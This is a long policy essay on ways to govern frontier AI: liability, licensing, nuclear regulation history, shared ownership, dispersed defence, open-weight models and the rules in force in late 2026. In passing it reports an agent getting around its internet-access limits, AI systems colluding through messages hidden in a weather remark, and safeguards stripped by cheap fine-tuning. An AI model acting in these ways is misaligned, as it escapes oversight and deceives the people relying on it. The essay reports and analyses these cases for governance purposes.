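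Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion does something with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion, so it counts only a tenth of the harm. In the earlier race model, a developer like that keeps hurrying until the harm is ten times as large as the level that would slow a developer who counted all of it.

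The institute suggests covering such uninsurable risks with larger punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. If the same practice had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, a $90 billion penalty for that accident would supply the missing $9 billion on average. But if the accident did $1 billion of damage, the penalty would be 90 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional. Congress might have more freedom than a jury to set such penalties.

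Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. A 1957 study for the government estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build without more protection. That year's Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. The cap was 8% of the estimated property damage, so victims would have borne the rest unless Congress voted them more.

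Congress later improved the terms for victims. From 1966 operators had to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, and from 1975 a pool funded by the operators gradually replaced the government's money. Each site now carries about $500 million of insurance. If damages exceeded that, every operator would have to contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. This is far more than the roughly $71 million that insurers paid after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but far less than the cost of compensation and decontamination after Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at about ¥12 trillion, or $100 billion.

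The act made a private industry possible by weakening one of the operators' reasons to be careful, so safety depended more on the regulator. But the pool gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The nuclear institute was backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant. An AI body without such backing would find it harder to discipline its most powerful members.

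### The power to stop work

A licence has little force if the state can't suspend it. In November 2026 Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), they would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, subject to a defined procedure.

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately would have made this much harder. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and take it to a single court in Washington. The government would need to prove an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin doubts whether even a credible 10% chance of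 human extinction in the next year would qualify. Under a normal licence, the company has to show that its work is safe. The draft would have reversed that burden, so the government could have intervened only when it already understood the danger.

There is good reason to limit the power, though, because a president could use it to punish a company for its politics. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recounts. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Such improvised decisions are hard for the public to judge and for companies to predict. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that any decision to block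 a model be time-limited and reversible. One way to protect both the public and companies would be to let a regulator stop work immediately, have an independent panel review the order within days, and require the company to show that it can resume safely.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing American law could not support a full licensing system. It found one promising power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. The act let the President approve voluntary agreements between companies and shield them from competition law. The institute thought these could include an agreement to pause.

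### The Atomic Energy Commission

Civilian nuclear power is a good test of this framework because it was a government monopoly that became a private industry under licence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors. It made the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it.

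The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers reported that nobody knew enough to be sure that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The commission did not publish the report and let construction begin. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In the mid-1960s the commission ordered an update to the 1957 accident study. The new worst-case estimate was as high as 45,000 deaths, and the commission kept it from the public until 1973.

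All of this could happen without corrupt officials, because the commission had staked its reputation on nuclear power and Congress judged it partly by how many reactors got built. At public hearings in 1972, engineers from the government's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics increasingly saw the commission as a promoter of the industry.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while a separate agency took over research, promotion and weapons. The oil crisis also contributed to the split, since President Nixon wanted an agency to concentrate on new sources of energy. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator.

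Anthropic's draft bill would repeat part of this mistake by giving the power to stop AI training to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

### Whether its successor became too strict

No member of the public has been shown to have died from radiation released in an American commercial reactor accident. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Its estimate for coal is about 25, mostly from air pollution.

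The construction record is much worse. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for decades. The Vogtle plant in Georgia was supposed to get two new reactors in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. They began operating in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

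Critics blame the regulator for much of this. Officials get the blame for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody builds, so they have reason to keep adding requirements. The company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one small reactor design for approval. Delay can also lead to deaths if coal plants supply the power instead. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much from coal would cause about 200 deaths at the average rate above, although modern coal plants are cleaner than average.

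The regulator's defenders can point out that orders collapsed five years before Three Mile Island, when demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt. France also regulated its reactors but built more than 50, mostly by repeating a few standard designs. Still, changing the rules during construction was expensive, and strict regulation and poor management probably made each other worse.

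The pressure on the regulator has since changed direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Legally separating the regulation of an industry from its promotion therefore doesn't guarantee the regulator's independence.

AI would be harder to license than nuclear reactors in two ways. A reactor design can stay in use for decades, but a company may replace its best AI model within months, so even an 18-month review would be far too slow. This favours a regulator with enough expert staff to decide quickly. The potential harm is also greater, because an AI regulator that is too lenient might risk a global disaster rather than a regional one, which favours a stricter regulator.

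### Open Global Investment

A licence determines what a company may do but not who owns it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in companies developing AGI. Each company's home government would set safety rules and could halt the development of more advanced models until the company met them. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

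Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. The choice involves much the same trade-off as merging the companies into a national project. To end up with one company, the government could refuse licences to the others or help the chosen company buy them.

He expects wide ownership to calm foreign governments, since a rival state that holds shares would gain from an American company's success. Shared ownership would also give influential people everywhere a reason to oppose a seizure of the company. To make seizure harder, the company could put data centres in several countries and install switches that would shut down its American ones if enough foreign governments agreed.

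He argues that this would spread power and profit more widely than a national project and need much less public money. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged only to them would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two approaches using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people share something equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

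That difference is modest, and it measures ownership better than control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, they would account for 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread as well, but founders and governments would have little reason to give theirs up.

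He thinks a joint laboratory like CERN would be slower to set up and worse at keeping secrets. An organisation like Intelsat would be closer to his model, but without private shareholders it would have fewer people with a personal reason to defend its independence. Both would also need new legal structures, whereas company law already exists. He accepts that China might be more willing to give up its own projects for an intergovernmental body than for an American company, though he considers either unlikely. He calls his model close to the status quo and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

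The main difficulty is that measures that protect a company from seizure can also protect it from regulation. If a regulator halted training for two years, shareholders might lose as much as they would from a punitive tax, and the influential people Bostrom wants to recruit to defend the company would have the same reason to fight the halt. Foreign governments that could switch off data centres to protect their investment might threaten to do so over a safety order. To avoid this, a government would have to state from the start that a safety order is not a seizure and that investors would get no compensation for it.

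### How far companies have restrained themselves

Without a licensing law, the decision to stop development rests mostly with the companies. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It replaced that pledge in February 2026 with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The original pledge would have mattered most for a company without such a lead, because that company is the most tempted to cut corners.

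Companies have still stopped work for shorter periods. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September it paused training again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Amodei.

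These decisions probably cost the companies money, so they should not be dismissed as publicity. Amodei also describes how good practice can spread. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi finds this useful but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and leading others to do the same.

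OpenAI's pauses followed problems it had found in its own systems, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, new laws or another embarrassing attack. They fit the race model, in which a developer becomes careful once it expects to bear enough of the harm itself. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year over a danger that was still uncertain, or while a rival was overtaking it. A law that applied to every domestic competitor would remove part of Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge. It would also take the decision to resume work away from the developer. After the September pause, OpenAI kept that decision for itself, saying it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

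## Dispersed development with strong defences

An international authority, a treaty council, a national project and a licensing agency all give a few people the power to decide how a dangerous technology develops. Supporters of dispersed development think nobody should have that power. They would leave development to many companies, universities and states that can check one another, and spend public money on defences that protect people no matter who causes the harm.

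Supporters of dispersed development doubt that a central body could ever know enough to steer a new technology. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners cannot collect what millions of people know about their own work. On a smaller scale, the American uranium committee's neglect of the British report on the atomic bomb came to light because Britain had a separate programme, whose own scientists asked questions. If one committee had run both countries' work, perhaps nobody would have asked.

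A single controller is also easier to capture. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to protect the public from nuclear power, but it hid its own worst accident estimate. *Welcome New Players*, from the Californian research group Foresight Institute, takes the American Constitution as a better model. The framers gave each official little power, set institutions against one another, and accepted slower government to avoid tyranny. Foresight wants many AI systems with different goals to restrain each other in the same way, but admits that this could fail if the systems deceive the people relying on them. Systems that can collude in secret are also poor checks on one another. In one experiment, an AI system hid forbidden news about a company in a remark about the weather, and a second system understood it.

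Several independent defences can also work better than one stronger defence. Suppose an attack has to get past three barriers that each stop 80% of attacks. If the barriers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 5% for a single barrier that stops 95%. But if one attack in twenty exploits a flaw that all three share, such as a fault in the operating system they all run on, nearly 6% succeed, slightly more than with the single barrier.

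### Four versions of the idea

Much of the theory comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied polycentric governance, in which many overlapping and partly independent bodies govern instead of one authority. In the early 1970s she and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis served by small suburban police forces with similar neighbourhoods served by the large city force. Reformers wanted to merge the small forces, but the study found that these generally did as well as the city force or better. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had looked after shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they can feed through the winter. Neighbours can easily count one another's cows, and anyone who breaks the rule pays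 a fine.

Törbel could survive its mistakes because one greedy farmer could damage only a meadow. If a village lost its pasture, other villages could learn from it. A pathogen that spreads worldwide would harm other communities before they could learn from the mistake. Ostrom argued that cities and states should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, but she didn't claim that local efforts could replace one.

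Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Buterin observes that some places favour defenders, as the mountains of Switzerland did, and he wants technology to give defenders a similar advantage everywhere. He proposes speeding up work on cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software that is mathematically proven to be correct, and tools for checking claims without a central censor. He prefers defences that no government or company controls, because whoever controls a defence can also misuse it.

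The main gap in d/acc is funding. A filter that removes viruses from the air protects everyone in the building, including those who didn't pay for it, so companies will make too few. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Buterin does not solve this problem. Nielsen suggests considering a tax on AI companies for the harm they do to others, much like a carbon tax.

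Secure software is essential to most of these plans, but it is scarce. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann say that most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs so that a break-in at one point doesn't spread. They attribute the scarcity to the trillions of dollars' worth of software already built on weaker foundations. They would build secure systems alongside the old ones until the old ones become obsolete, much as cities make owners strengthen buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They don't expect a disaster to speed this up, because frightened organisations tend to spend more on the familiar methods that have just failed them.

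Peterson and colleagues also propose an "active shield" against biological weapons and future weapons built atom by atom. A network of devices would detect attacks, respond to them and check one another for faults. It would reveal its recordings to people only if someone crossed a line that everyone had agreed on beforehand. Engineers would publish the design, and all countries would have to switch it on together. The US National Security Agency tried part of this idea in its ThinThread programme, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. Governments might weaken the shield in the same way after a frightening attack. The shield would also have what Peterson and colleagues call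 an effective monopoly of force. Spreading the devices among many owners would not disperse that power unless people could still change the rules the devices enforced.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour dispersal because they expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them around it. They think a similar delay will give institutions time to adapt to AI. They also argue that an AI model often lacks the context to recognise misuse, since a persuasive email looks much the same whether it is for a salesman or a fraudster. They therefore want defenders to work mainly on protections outside the model, such as email filters and software repairs, an approach they call resilience. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands because that would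 be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few systems that might fail.

Their forecast is plausible for most businesses but less reassuring about attacks. Slow adoption by businesses did not delay the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

These authors all value defence but disagree about the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people are about to lose control of a superintelligence. Buterin takes the risk of extinction seriously. In 2025 he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Peterson and colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every intellectual task, and they hope that rules of voluntary exchange will still hold. Both Buterin's proposed cut, which he treats as a last resort, and the active shield would need worldwide coordination, which supporters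 of dispersal usually hope to avoid.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All four versions assume that defenders can keep up with attackers. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the strongest reasons to doubt this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

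Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Real ones need scarce material, but suppose that in 1933 Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. If he explained why physicists should keep quiet, he would spread the secret, and if he didn't explain, few would listen. A government could close physics departments, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments might ban glass and batteries, search homes, and execute people for owning the materials. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make more of them.

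According to the hypothesis, continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

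| Type | Imagined case | Why disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people want mass destruction and can cause it |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Millions of people gain from acts that each do slight harm |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody foresees the danger, so even people who cooperate well go ahead |

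Dispersed development looks weakest against the first type. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take thousands of them or just one. In 2002, long before d/acc, he proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. But if attack still has the advantage over defence once both are fully developed, he thinks this can only buy time.

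He concludes that a general solution would require preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to restrain states. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers, who can send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

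Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also says he has left out most of the arguments against such surveillance. One is that whoever ran it would be the single controller that supporters of dispersal fear. Another is that the software would have to recognise preparations for a weapon that its designers might never have heard of. However, Peterson and colleagues accept that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. They disagree with Bostrom more about who should see the results than about how much to monitor.

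### The unilateralist's curse

Dispersal can be dangerous even if nobody wants to do harm. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the group will do what its most optimistic member thinks best.

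If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten actors and a 5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With twenty actors it is about 64%. To keep the combined chance for ten actors to 5%, each would have to reduce its own to about 0.5%.

Bostrom and colleagues model a group of actors who all want to serve the common good, but whose estimates of a project's value each contain a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors share what they know, defer to the group, or demand stronger evidence before acting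 alone. In one version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

The formula assumes that actors make their mistakes independently. If ten laboratories all relied on the same expert, they would either all release the harmful thing or all hold it back, and the chance of release would stay at 5%. Independent mistakes make a harmful release more likely when there are ten developers, though they made it less likely that all three barriers would fail. The curse also affects centralised frameworks that give their members a veto. If ten members each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safety measure, at least one would block it about 40% of the time.

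*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history does not support the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many valuable inventions and reforms began with someone who ignored the majority. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but it is weaker for releases that could kill on a mass scale, because most past mistakes did limited damage and no one would have survived to record a mistake that ended civilisation.

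### Surviving without a surveillance state

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts Bostrom's premise that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, takes the danger more seriously but looks for a different solution. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends partly on what people build. In 1900 no state could have threatened humanity's survival, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense. He thinks biological engineering now puts world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

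He models his response on fire safety. People changed the world around matches, with better materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than making matches harmless. He applies the same idea to disease and notes that secure laboratory space costs at most a few times as much as San Francisco property. He thinks societies could afford much safer buildings if they had to, although he doesn't want everyone to live in a laboratory.

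This kind of defence is expensive. Nielsen reports that as of 2014 the United States spent over $300 billion a year on fire safety, or more than $900 per person. That is over six times Bostrom's estimate of the cost of watching everybody. A government that looked only at cost might well choose surveillance.

Nielsen accepts some surveillance, since fire alarms and aviation inspectors also depend on watching for danger. He looks for forms that give the watchers as little power as possible. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, could compare an encrypted order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences and learn only whether they matched. In 2023 he called the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least the liberties they have now. He admits nobody yet knows how to build one.

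Nielsen (2024) also concedes, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, that some weapons might defeat every defence. He calls these dominant "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple instructions for a catastrophe that almost nothing could prevent once people knew them. The only protection would be to stop the research that leads to them, and he expects superintelligence to bring such discoveries closer. So Nielsen has a good answer to vulnerabilities that better buildings or medicines could remove, but not yet to the worst cases that Bostrom describes.

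### Openly released AI models

Some AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to run and alter. In 2026 the best open models still trail the best closed ones, probably by months rather than years. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at roughly a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025, though the two estimates used different methods. Smaller open models need little equipment. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, came with compressed versions for people to run on their own machines.

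The main argument for restricting open models is that users can remove their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that this could take only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. In 2023 a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. The group concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain such a virus, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were.

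Vinicius Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, replies that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's customer service for retraining models, for less than $0.20. Closed models therefore need better protection, but closing a model still adds some protection, because OpenAI can inspect what customers submit, ban them or shut the service down. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model to their own computers.

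Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and unsupervised tools. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules, but they concern chip exports and office policies rather than limits on publishing model weights. They also don't show how many people the rules stopped.

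His argument about fairness is stronger. Only 39 countries host the large public data centres that rent out computing power, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, so an open one may be their only way to adapt AI to their own languages and laws without sending data abroad. A general ban on open models would make them depend even more on a few foreign companies.

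A licensing law based on training compute would miss much of the problem, because removing safeguards takes almost no compute. Gomes would put safeguards into the chips and create an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear plants. His defence of open models therefore also relies on a central institution.

Restrictions in one country would have limited effect, since a single release anywhere is enough to make a harmful model available worldwide. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of publishing such a model, persuading ten of them never to publish would lower the overall chance substantially, from 64% to 40%, but the remaining risk would still be large. Restrictions would also add little safety if the model gave an attacker no more help than a search engine or an existing open model. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators should measure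 how much risk a model adds beyond such existing tools (its marginal risk), rather than simply show that it can produce something dangerous.

If open models will catch up anyway, withholding a model's weights helps only if defenders use the time. A company that finds that its new closed model can break into common software could give the software's makers access first. Three months might be enough to repair many of the flaws, but not to replace the insecure foundations that Peterson and colleagues describe, or to fit air filters in every school. The case for withholding weights is strongest for models that would substantially help someone make a pathogen, because defences against pathogens take years to build.

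## What governments had in place in late 2026

By late November 2026 no government had fully adopted any of the five frameworks. The United States relied mainly on voluntary agreements with its AI companies, although in June it had used export controls against one company's newest models. The European Union had a binding law on AI. China made companies register AI services before offering them to the public, and Britain tested the models that companies chose to share. The American and Chinese governments had promised to talk to each other about AI, but neither had agreed to limit AI development.

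### Federal reviews in the United States

American officials examine some AI models before release, but companies do not have to take part. President Trump set out the current system in an executive order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

Under the US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials can help choose. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence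 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing AI models. It also does not penalise companies that refuse a review, though *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that those companies might find it harder to win government contracts. A developer can ask about a model it is still building, but does not need approval to train it.

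These tests cover only hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test unreleased models for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the new reviews are. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finished the detailed rules in early August but did not describe them. The rules were still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

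De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that governments should review such models but thinks they should publish the threshold for a review. American export rules long did this for encryption. Companies could look up the key length that triggered the controls, while the government kept its methods for assessing products secret. Hacking ability is harder to quantify than key length, but even an approximate public threshold would let outsiders notice when a company had skipped a review.

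The federal government does not build frontier AI, and private companies still own the most capable general models. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for scientific AI. In the order, he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials.

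### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order ruled out compulsory licences under the new review system, the Commerce Department used a different law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

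Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule that lets it require a licence when something might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

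Both uses were new. The department had not previously treated access to a model as an export, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days earlier, the company had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. It was already in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The reported weakness could have justified quick action, but the dispute makes it hard for outsiders to rule out a political motive.

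On 26 June the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. During the same period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for two weeks at the government's request, and nobody published the criteria for choosing those partners.

The episode shows that the American government can get a model off the market within a day. But export controls are a poor substitute for a licensing law, because they restrict foreign access rather than dangerous development. They might not stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States and letting only American employees use it.

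### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. It also promises to have an internal team check these controls and an outside auditor or evaluator assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

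The accord has no legal force, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority will receive the audit reports or be able to punish a company for what they reveal. A company that lied about an audit might still face some legal risk, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers. But none of the four promises would make a company delay a release, and an honest company could keep all of them while taking risks that a regulator would reject.

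Leading developers had already promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would test their systems before release, so the accord's main additions are the checks on each company's own controls and the board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation official. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

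On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As Görgen notes, the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one. In recent American documents, "super intelligence" therefore covers ordinary AI as well as superintelligence in the usual sense.

Trump has suggested a ten-member committee to oversee the AI industry but has not said who would serve on it or what powers it would have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to start a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. In August Congress was considering one bill requiring independent audits and another requiring the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

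### State laws

The binding American rules on frontier AI developers come from two states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both mainly target companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

California requires these companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. This last duty is unusual, because most AI rules apply only once a company offers a model to customers. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law has similar requirements and sets up an office to oversee the developers.

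Neither state requires a licence. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would probably comply with both laws. The federal government could also challenge the laws, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets developers train such models under these conditions, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training with a tenth as many calculations.

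The duties began in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, examine a model directly and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Levi and colleagues contrast these binding rules with the lighter American approach.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
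| Calculations that trigger the main duties | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
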